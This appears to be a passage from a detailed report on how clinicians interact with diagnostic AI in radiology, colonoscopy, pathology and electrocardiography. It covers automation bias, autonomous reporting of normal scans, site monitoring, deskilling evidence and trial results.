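In the chest radiograph experiment, the assistant displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with example images, but only if the displayed confidence was low. Other physicians did better with boxes only if it was high. A display that suits one group may not suit the other. The researchers chose the confidence figures at random, so the experiment can't show whether a figure that reflects how likely the advice is to be right helps readers spot errors.

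In Baltay's study, a score of 0% meant that the AI was exactly on the border between its two answers, but a student could easily have thought it meant the AI was certain to be wrong.

**Performance feedback.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks of advanced AI, suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Chen and colleagues tried this with radiologists at least 30 days after the radiologists' first session. They showed each radiologist how that radiologist, the AI, and the two together had performed in that session. The radiologists had to answer a question about these results before continuing, and then read scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

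In the second session, the radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 78.4% of cases compared with 75.5% of final answers in the first session. Accuracy on the 50 scans common to both sessions did not measurably improve (64.7%, compared with 65.7% before). The median reading time fell to 116 seconds. A later analysis of the same data in Chen's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (2025), suggests that the radiologists had become somewhat better at choosing when to follow the AI. Because feedback and early display were introduced together, the study can't separate their effects.

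**Withholding uncertain output.** If middling probabilities do harm, software could show only the confident ones and leave radiologists to read the other cases unaided. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from their data that the best arrangement would send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They did not test this in a hospital. The estimate also depends on the mistakes radiologists made in the experiment. If training could correct these, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI.

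PRAIM comes closest to a practical test of withholding advice. Its software showed neither a normal tag nor an alert for about two-fifths of examinations, those between clearly normal and highly suspicious. Cancer detection rose, but the study can't show how much withholding advice contributed. Readers who know the rule can also infer from the lack of a tag or alert that the software did not find the case clear-cut.

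*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether second readers behave differently when they know who read the mammogram first. They corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader was AI, and in 13.6% when they did not know. For the same kind of error, they were about twice as likely to overturn the AI as to overturn a colleague. This scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI.

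The readers were also better at correcting some errors than others. They rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A general warning to be sceptical probably helps most where readers can already recognise the mistake.

### Is a reader a good safeguard?

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a clinician to catch the software's errors. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies raise doubts about whether readers and software reliably catch each other's mistakes. They warn that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to oversee the software.

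The invented example at the start of this section shows how weak a safeguard readers can be against software errors. If the software is right in 90% of cases, it makes ten errors in 100 cases. Unaided readers would have got six of those ten cases right, but aided readers get only three or four. Aided readers also reject nine of the 90 correct outputs. They score 84.5% overall, which is better than they would score unaided but worse than the software's 90%. Chen's radiologists also did better with the software than without it, but worse than the software alone.

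*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

The main counterargument is that patients can benefit even if readers miss many of the software's errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that readers of radiographs gained 3.6 to 13 percentage points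 in sensitivity when aided by AI, and rates the evidence that AI helps them as moderately strong.

These studies have weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies they reviewed, and on average nearly half of the patients in the image sets had cancer. But the MASAI trial, which randomised women in ordinary screening, also found that AI support led to more cancers being detected, with almost no increase in false alarms.

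Experiments on automation bias give readers wrong advice far more often than good software would, in 30% of the main mammography cases and 25% of the chest radiographs. They are designed to measure what happens when the software fails, while the trials measure the average effect over all patients, so both sets of results can be correct. If the software is usually right, patients benefit on average, but a patient whose cancer it misses may be worse off than with an unaided reader.

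The reply therefore supports using software with a reader, but it doesn't show that the reader is an effective check. A reader who is a weak check can still be useful. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists had information that the AI lacked, and an ideal combination of the two would have had an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. A department that relies on its readers to catch errors could test them by recording their verdicts on a sample of cases before they see the software's output, then checking how often they keep a correct verdict when the software is wrong.

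## Software that reports an image without a reader

If readers are a weak check on software, a department might do better to let the software report some examinations alone and have readers report the rest. Regulators already allow this for several products, including IDx-DR for eye photographs, ChestLink for chest radiographs and Vara's software for mammograms. Each of these three may issue only a narrow kind of result.

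### Three examples

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a clinician interpreting them. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 for use in primary care, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year.

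ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports only chest radiographs without abnormalities. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that the software checks for 75 kinds of abnormality and forwards the radiograph to a radiologist if it finds one. ChestLink has had a European certificate for autonomous use since 2022.

Hospitals introduce ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs it on a couple of years of a hospital's old radiographs to estimate how many it could report. The software then runs in the background while Oxipit and the hospital examine every mismatch with the radiologists' reports. It issues reports itself only after this stage, with periodic audits.

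Oxipit claims that ChestLink can take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting, with a sensitivity above 99%. In a British test, ChestLink confidently reported only about 12% of radiographs as normal (9,821 of 82,761), according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 radiographs that the software classified as normal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. The test included hospital inpatients, so a clinic that mostly examines healthy people could probably use it to report a larger share.

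Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports. The clinic does 110,000 chest examinations a year in total. The Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway started more cautiously, with a pilot in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists to review and autonomous use is a later goal (Oxipit, 2025). British hospitals can't use it autonomously, because the law requires a human to sign each report.

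Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging software company, announced in March that it was buying Oxipit and would seek approval for its products in more countries. The announcement doesn't give the number of hospitals where ChestLink works alone. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, write that autonomous reporting is not yet done on a large scale.

Vara's product is the newest of the three. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software was the first with European certification to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it doesn't apply to a woman who has found a lump.

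European programmes may now adopt this arrangement if their national guidelines permit it, but Vara expects none to do so immediately. The company puts its share of Germany's screening programme at more than 50% in one document and more than 60% in another. Those figures cover all uses of its software, so they don't show how many women receive a result that no radiologist has checked.

### Why "clearly normal" came first

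Normal examinations are the largest group in screening, at about 97% of mammograms by Vara's estimate. Their reports are the simplest because they don't have to locate a finding, measure it or recommend treatment. RAD Magazine's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* reports that Oxipit's developers chose radiographs that any radiologist would consider normal. Radiologists often disagree about findings, and Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives this as a reason for leaving examinations with findings to them.

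The software can also leave any doubtful case to a radiologist, who reads it as usual. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports that Danish researchers tested how much work a chest radiograph program could take over at different thresholds. They called a radiograph unremarkable if it showed nothing clinically important.

| Unremarkable radiographs cleared | Remarkable radiographs missed |
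|---|---|
| 24.5% | 0.1% |
| 47.1% | 1% |
| 52.7% | 2% |

In the second row, the software clears nearly twice as many unremarkable radiographs as in the first, but it misses ten times as many remarkable ones. In the last row, it misses twice as many remarkable radiographs as in the row before and clears only slightly more unremarkable ones.

Letting software decide that a woman has cancer would be much harder. In MASAI, radiologists did not recall most of the women in the top 1% for risk. Without a radiologist, every woman in that group might have had further tests.

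However, mistakes in normal results are harder to discover. Follow-up tests reveal the error when a woman is recalled by mistake, but a woman cleared by mistake may not learn of it until she has symptoms or attends her next screening.

"Normal" also has no standard definition. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that some studies count only radiographs without chronic changes as normal, while others also include those with minor findings. The definition affects the share of radiographs that software can clear and what a "normal" result means for a patient with an old lung disease.

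This makes published results hard to compare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which the share of radiographs cleared ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The program that cleared 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033).

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger was their own study of 575,549 preventive examinations in Russia. The software cleared 54.8% of them and missed 290 abnormal radiographs, about one in every 1,100 it cleared. The study recorded no false alarms among some 260,000 flagged radiographs. This is hard to believe, because 45% of the people examined would then have had an abnormality, and the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%.

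### How many missed cancers count as added harm

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 of them have cancer. Software clears 50,000 examinations, including those of 12 women with cancer. A cleared woman's risk of having cancer is about 1 in 4,200, compared with 1 in 167 for everyone screened.

Autonomous reporting misses all 12 cancers, but human readers would have missed some of them too. If readers would have found seven, the added harm is seven missed cancers, because the other five women would have received a normal result either way.

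The software's sensitivity doesn't show how many of the 12 cancers human readers would find. Double reading in MASAI had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and at that rate readers would find about nine. But cancers that software classifies as clearly normal are probably harder to see than most, so the true number may be lower.

To measure how many cancers autonomous reporting would miss, researchers need readers to check the examinations the software cleared, without seeing its output. The women these readers recall then need the usual tests. Any cancers the tests confirm are ones that readers would have found and autonomous reporting would have missed. Researchers also need to follow all the cleared women until the next screening round and count the interval cancers, which shows how many cancers both the software and the readers missed.

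Once a programme stops reading the cleared examinations, it can no longer make the first of these measurements. Cancers will still appear among the cleared women, but the programme won't know which ones a reader would have caught.

Two studies provide rough estimates. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Using software to sort them could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The 2.7% is the right kind of figure because it leaves out cancers that the readers also missed. In our example, if readers normally find 450 of the 600 cancers, missing seven of those would be a loss of 1.6%.

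The other estimate comes from PRAIM, which Vara presents as important evidence for its certificate. As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous reporting, so its increase in cancer detection can't be credited to removing readers. The radiologists found 20 cancers among roughly 155,000 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or six or seven in 50,000, which gives some idea of how many would be missed without them. They could see the normal tag, so they might have found more without it.

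The harm from each missed cancer also depends on how long the diagnosis is delayed and how far the tumour grows in that time. Some cancers would never have harmed the woman. Autonomous reporting also spares some healthy women a recall that a reader would have ordered.

A fair trial would compare autonomous reporting with readers who use the same software on every examination. If the software's marks help readers find ten more cancers among the other 50,000 examinations, the programme finds a net three more cancers after subtracting the seven lost. But it could find the ten without losing the seven if readers used the marks and still read every examination.

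### How Vara monitors each site

Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, sets the operating point for each screening site and then tracks changes in mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these signals go outside defined limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that EU law will require. Neither its press release nor its chief executive's post gives the limits, the share of examinations cleared or the number of cancers missed.

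Each site needs its own threshold because the same score can correspond to different levels of risk on different machines. Suppose the software clears examinations that score below 20. A new machine produces smoother images, and every score falls by five points. An examination that would have scored 24 now scores 19, so the software clears it even though the woman's risk is the same. Lowering the threshold to 15 would correct this.

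Some changes would show up quickly. If a site screens 100 women a day and the software normally clears about 50, a day with 70 cleared would be well outside the usual variation. Vara doesn't specify which signals it checks each day, but the share cleared would be an obvious one to include.

The cancer detection rate responds much more slowly. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and detects 12 cancers could easily detect eight the next month by chance. If the software deteriorated and the number of added missed cancers doubled from seven to 14 per 100,000 women, this site would miss fewer than two more cancers a year. Its yearly total of about 144 detected cancers could vary by two dozen in either direction by chance. The detection rate would therefore reveal a serious failure but probably not a gradual decline in accuracy.

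Nash and colleagues warn that such a decline, known as drift, can follow changes in patients, equipment or diagnostic criteria. Hospitals normally check their radiologists through discrepancy audits, in which colleagues review finished reports, but these audits don't work if no radiologist has written a report. The researchers suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared radiographs instead.

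Random checks need to be large. In the screening example, a 5% sample of the cleared examinations would cover 2,500 women. Readers would find an average of 0.35 cancers per sample, and in about seven samples out of ten they would find none. Re-reading a random sample is still useful for catching a sudden failure, but a programme would have to combine samples over years to estimate the added harm.

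Returning a site to full reading also requires enough radiologists. Having two radiologists read each of 100,000 examinations takes 200,000 readings. If the software clears half of the examinations and one radiologist reads each of the others, only 50,000 readings are needed. A site that had reduced its staff to match would need four times as many readings when it returned to full reading, and it might have adopted the software because it was already short of radiologists.

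### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research made a general case for dividing the work between radiologists and software. Radiologists who read an image with software may accept its findings too readily or ignore them when they are right. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." If the two have separate tasks, radiologists no longer have to make that judgement on every image.

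The editorial proposes three arrangements. In the first, software prepares the clinical background from the health record before the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image and software then writes the report. The third is case allocation, in which software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. Only case allocation can remove the radiologist from an examination entirely. Rajpurkar and Topol don't recommend full automation, and they want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes.

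The best experimental support for dividing cases between radiologists and software comes from Agarwal's study, which estimated that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Rajpurkar also co-authored that study, so its support isn't independent. MASAI is evidence against dividing cases as a general rule, because its radiologists shared every case with the software and cancer detection still rose. The argument for division is therefore strongest where readers add little to what the software does alone, as measured by the number of cancers they would have found among the examinations it cleared.

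Software that only allocates cases can also influence the reader. A radiologist who knows that the software clears normal examinations also knows that it did not clear the one on the screen. Nash and colleagues warn that this knowledge could bias readers towards seeing an abnormality, particularly because programs set to miss very little also flag many healthy patients.

A radiologist reading a chest radiograph may notice an abnormality unrelated to the target disease. Software may clear the same image because it was not trained to detect that abnormality. Oxipit says that the 75 findings its related ChestEye software supports cover 90% of the pathologies a hospital encounters daily. The software might still withhold clearance from some images showing the other 10% because they look unusual.

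A correct normal result can also be incomplete. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the radiograph is normal. The 62-year-old woman with a six-week cough might also need one if the rib completely hid her nodule. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image can't.

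Radiologists also miss findings. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study from 2023, software flagged 99.1% of abnormal radiographs, while the radiologists' original reports identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The software achieved this by flagging most radiographs, and could have cleared only 7.8% of them.

In the later Danish study with three thresholds, software set to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports missed more critical findings than the radiologists did. The lead researcher suggested that this was because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. Software may therefore be safer than a reader at a cautious threshold but more dangerous at one that saves more work.

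Beger and colleagues describe a future in which radiologists receive mainly ambiguous, rare or high-stakes cases. Nash and colleagues worry that this would tire radiologists, and that without regularly seeing normal cases they might lose confidence in calling an image normal. Trainees would have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like.

This concern grows with the share of normal cases the software removes. In the screening example, cancer would be present in 1.2% of the remaining examinations instead of 0.6%, so almost all the women whose images readers saw would still be healthy. In the 2023 Danish study, clearing 120 radiographs would have reduced the share of normal ones on the radiologists' list only from 28% to 22%. The concern is much stronger for a program that clears nearly every normal image.

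At the reading speeds measured in PRAIM, clearing the 57% of examinations that the software tagged as normal would save only about 40% of the reading time, because the rest take longer to read.

Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists more frequent breaks and mixing some randomly chosen normal radiographs back into their lists. If the radiologists didn't know which radiographs the software had cleared, their readings of these could also serve as the audit.

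## The same pattern in colonoscopy, pathology and electrocardiography

Clinicians in colonoscopy, pathology and electrocardiography also interpret images or signals, and software in these fields draws marks and suggests diagnoses much as it does in radiology. But working conditions differ, which affects what clinicians can do with the output.

| Material | Who usually sees the output | Time to respond | Chance of a second look |
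|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph or mammogram | Radiologist | Minutes to days | Any reader can reopen the stored image |
| Live video of the bowel | Endoscopist, while steering the camera | Seconds | Only until the camera comes out |
| Tissue slide | Pathologist | Days, or minutes during an operation | The laboratory keeps the slide and can add stains |
| Electrocardiogram | Often a paramedic, emergency doctor or family doctor | Minutes if a heart attack is possible | A new tracing takes a few minutes |

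### Boxes on live video

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls the camera back while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, which are polyps that can develop into cancer. CADe software draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The endoscopist decides whether to remove it, and a pathologist usually examines the tissue afterwards.

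A radiologist and a program analyze the same finished image, but an endoscopist produces the image while interpreting it. In ASGBI's *The AI in the room*, a clinician recalls feeling briefly irritated when software flagged a flat lesion that the clinician had just missed. The alert was useful because the camera was still in place and could go back. A recording viewed after the examination shows only the parts of the bowel that the camera faced. The software can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist never flattened.

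### Polyps found and cancers prevented

Researchers have run more randomised trials of computer-assisted detection in colonoscopy than of most radiology products. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarise 44 of these trials, with more than 30,000 patients, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. The last three rows of the table below come from a computer model, because none of the trials measured cancers or deaths over the following years.

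| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Share of adenomas missed (six trials) | 35% | 16% |
| Advanced adenomas found per 100 colonoscopies | 12 | 13 |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic (harmless) polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Patients needing follow-up over ten years, per 10,000 | 2,645 | 3,280 |
| Bowel cancers over ten years, per 10,000 | 82 | 71 |
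| Bowel cancer deaths over ten years, per 10,000 | 15 | 13 |

Advanced adenomas, which are large or look more dangerous under the microscope, are the most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found only slightly more of them with the software, and the increase could be due to chance. Most of the additional adenomas they found overall were tiny.

The model predicts that, for every 10,000 people, 635 more would need follow-up and 11 fewer would develop cancer, or about 58 additional people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. The benefit is uncertain, because the estimate for cancers ranges from 35 fewer to 17 more. The model also relies on an observed link between endoscopists' adenoma detection rates and their patients' later cancers. Endoscopists with high rates may find more adenomas of every kind, including dangerous ones. If software mainly helps endoscopists find more tiny adenomas,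 the same rise in the detection rate should prevent fewer cancers than the model predicts.

Newer trials show the same pattern. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that analysed 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals. Endoscopists found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase came mainly from adenomas of 5 mm or less. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly differed (0.26, against 0.24), but more patients in the software group qualified for a follow-up colonoscopy after three to five years (10.4%, against 7.2%).

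Less experienced endoscopists seem to benefit more from the software. In Taiwan, juniors had a detection rate of 58.0% with it and 47.9% without it, while seniors showed no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a German trial in which all ten examiners had more than ten years' experience. Their detection rates were 34.5% with software and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

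### Three recommendations from shared evidence

Expert panels disagreed in 2025 about whether endoscopists should use software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) suggested not using it routinely in their *BMJ* guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy voted 13 to 6 to suggest using it for screening and for follow-up of earlier polyps. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it, citing the very low certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*.

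The panels had largely the same evidence. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the American association and *The BMJ*'s guideline group collaborated on the review, and the European panel used evidence tables from the same group. The European and *BMJ* panels differed over what a well-informed patient would want. The *BMJ* panel gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies and anxiety, which are likely, and the European majority gave more weight to the possibility of avoiding cancer. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, neither panel had studies of patients' views on this software, so both had to guess what patients would want. Both called their recommendations weak, which leaves room for a patient to choose differently.

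In March 2026, NICE, England's health technology assessor, provisionally allowed the National Health Service to use six AI products for detecting polyps for four years while their makers gather more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). For now, software that suggests whether a polyp is harmless can be used only in research.

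A reliable suggestion of this kind could spare patients and laboratories a lot of work. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* cites an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 tiny polyps to prevent one cancer. Under European standards, endoscopists may leave tiny polyps in the last part of the bowel if their visual diagnosis reaches 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. But if the endoscopist leaves a polyp in place, the pathologist has no tissue to check, so a wrong suggestion would be harder to discover than a false box, which at worst leads to an unnecessary removal.

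### Detection after endoscopists get used to the software

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre.

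The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before their centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was on.

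The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients examined without AI had needed a colonoscopy. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had made some of those initial rates unusually high.

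In the second period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, estimates that this product, ENDO-AID, raises detection by about 26%, which would have taken the rate to nearly 36%. Either the endoscopists became much less attentive even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also account for some of the fall in unaided detection.

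Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If using the software makes endoscopists worse at working without it, trials that compare aided and unaided colonoscopies by the same people will exaggerate its benefit. The Taiwanese trial is a partial check on this. Its unaided detection rate was 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second, so skill did not decline steadily over nearly three years. This comparison would, however, miss an early drop that then levelled off.

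Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of their 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
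| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. Among experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower (range: 24% lower to 12% higher). This is consistent with a small lasting loss, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in odds in Poland. The result is less certain for the inexperienced group, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after removal and all seven had gained experience in the meantime.

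The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may occur while endoscopists alternate between aided and unaided work, as they did in Poland, and fade after the software is removed. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and the adenomas that the Polish endoscopists stopped finding were probably small, because they found about as many advanced adenomas after the software was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062 per colonoscopy). Missing some tiny adenomas should do little harm if finding more of them prevents few cancers.

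Learning with the software may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with it later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists. ACCEPT, the large trial that the Polish centres belonged to, may clarify whether any of these changes affects cancer rates. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* describes such studies as essential to settling this question.

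### A lung pathology trial and the meaning of agreement

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. Their work resembles radiology in that the software's user is a specialist and the slide stays available. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* includes a randomised trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, with and without the software's prediction, four weeks apart. This gave 5,264 aided observations, each paired with an unaided observation of the same case by the same pathologist.

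The pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it. They went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 observations (9.1%) and from right to wrong in 32 (0.6%). Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among junior pathologists and 4.4 among seniors. The median time per case was 95 seconds without the software and 76 seconds with it.

In 93 observations, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched one of the software's 120 wrong predictions. The researchers describe this as pathologists adopting the wrong label, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software.

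Some slides mislead both pathologists and software. For example, a benign change can look malignant to both, and the pathologist would then have called it cancer even without the software. When only two diagnoses are possible, two wrong answers for the same slide always match, so agreement with a wrong output doesn't show that the output misled the pathologist. Showing that requires a diagnosis that would have been right without the output. In this trial, 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong to match the prediction.

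Twelve out of 120 is 10%, which understates how easily the software misled the pathologists, because 81 of the unaided diagnoses were already wrong. At most 39 were correct, and the pathologists gave up at least 31% of those for the software's wrong diagnosis. This is a rough estimate because there were so few cases. The wrong predictions may also have done some harm in the other 81, by reassuring pathologists who might otherwise have had doubts and ordered another test.

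Rejecting correct advice was the more common error. The overall accuracy implies that aided pathologists made about 440 errors, and that the software had been right in roughly 340 of them. The software's predictions were right 97.7% of the time. With its help, the pathologists were more accurate than they had been unaided but less accurate than the software alone, as in several of the radiology experiments.

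While a patient is still on the operating table, the laboratory freezes a piece of tissue, and the pathologist tells the surgeon within minutes whether it is malignant. In a trial conducted away from the operating theatre, accuracy on these frozen sections rose from 76.8% to 88.0% with the software. The laboratory later prepares better slides from preserved tissue, but by then the surgeon has already acted on the first answer.

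The researchers also propose skipping some second reviews when the software is confident. In a separate study of consecutive patients, the software could have removed the need for a second pathologist's review in 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections. Every biopsy that it confidently called malignant was malignant, as were 99.1% of the frozen sections. However, the researchers chose the score thresholds on these same patients to meet a target of at least 99%. Results would probably be somewhat worse in new patients, and one fewer pathologist would be checking for errors.

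### The diagnosis printed on an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. For decades, ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis at the top of the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm. Traditional programs measure the height, width and timing of the waves and apply rules written by experts. The user sees the suggestion from the start, and the tracing usually has no mark showing which part led to it.

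The first person to see the printout is often not a heart specialist. A paramedic or family doctor who reads few ECGs has the most to gain from a correct suggestion but is least able to recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist may review the tracing after treatment has begun.

*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) tested how a printout of the computer's interpretation affected internal medicine residents' reading of electrocardiograms. When the printout was correct, the residents identified 68.1% of findings correctly with it and 53.1% without it. When it was wrong, they identified 48.3% with it and 56.7% without it, a fall that could be due to chance. By the formula for aided accuracy, a printout with these effects would help overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time.

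In the same experiment, residents gave the printout's wrong answer 67.7% of the time when they saw the printout and 34.6% of the time when they didn't, so about half of their agreement with wrong advice would have happened without it. The lung pathology trial needs the same comparison.

Wrong printouts also affected the treatment of real patients. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun and colleagues, 2004) reviewed ECGs from 1,085 patients for whom the machine had reported atrial fibrillation, and found that the report was wrong for 382 of them. Doctors corrected the mistake in about three-quarters of these patients but not in the other 92, and 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, such as drugs to prevent blood clots.

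### Current software for heart attacks

In the most urgent heart attacks, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart, and doctors need to reopen it quickly. The traditional sign is a raised segment on the ECG (ST elevation), but some patients with a blocked artery don't have it. Newer programs learn from the ECGs of patients whose arteries doctors later examined, so they can detect other patterns that indicate a blockage.

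Herman and colleagues (2024) tested one such program in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence-powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion myocardial infarction*. Its sensitivity for a blocked artery was 80.6%, compared with 32.5% for the standard ST-elevation criteria, and its specificity was 93.7%, compared with 97.7%. If 1,000 people came to an emergency department with chest pain and 20 had a blocked artery, the program would find 16 of them and raise about 62 false alarms. The standard criteria would find six or seven and raise about 23 false alarms. The additional false alarms matter because each could mean calling in a treatment team at night.

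*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction via Electrocardiogram* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Taiwan that measured the effect on treatment. The software analysed the ECGs of more than 43,000 patients and, in one group, alerted a cardiologist when it detected an ST-elevation heart attack. Among emergency patients who had one, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 minutes without. Only a small fraction of the patients had this type of heart attack, so the trial provides little evidence about deaths.

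A clinician who doubts the output can record another ECG within minutes and order a blood test for heart damage. This is more informative than a second look at the same radiograph, because the tracing can change as the heart attack develops. But it takes time that a patient with a blocked artery may not have. The Taiwanese alerts saved time because they went straight to a cardiologist who could start treatment. In LungIMPACT, chest radiographs were reported faster, but patients waited just as long for a CT scan.

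## Where the law puts the line between support and decision

Almost all the programs described so far analyse an image or a signal such as an electrocardiogram. In the United States, this makes them medical devices, even if a clinician makes the final decision. Software that works from the text of a health record can be exempt from device regulation under certain conditions, so two programs that give the same advice may be subject to very different rules.

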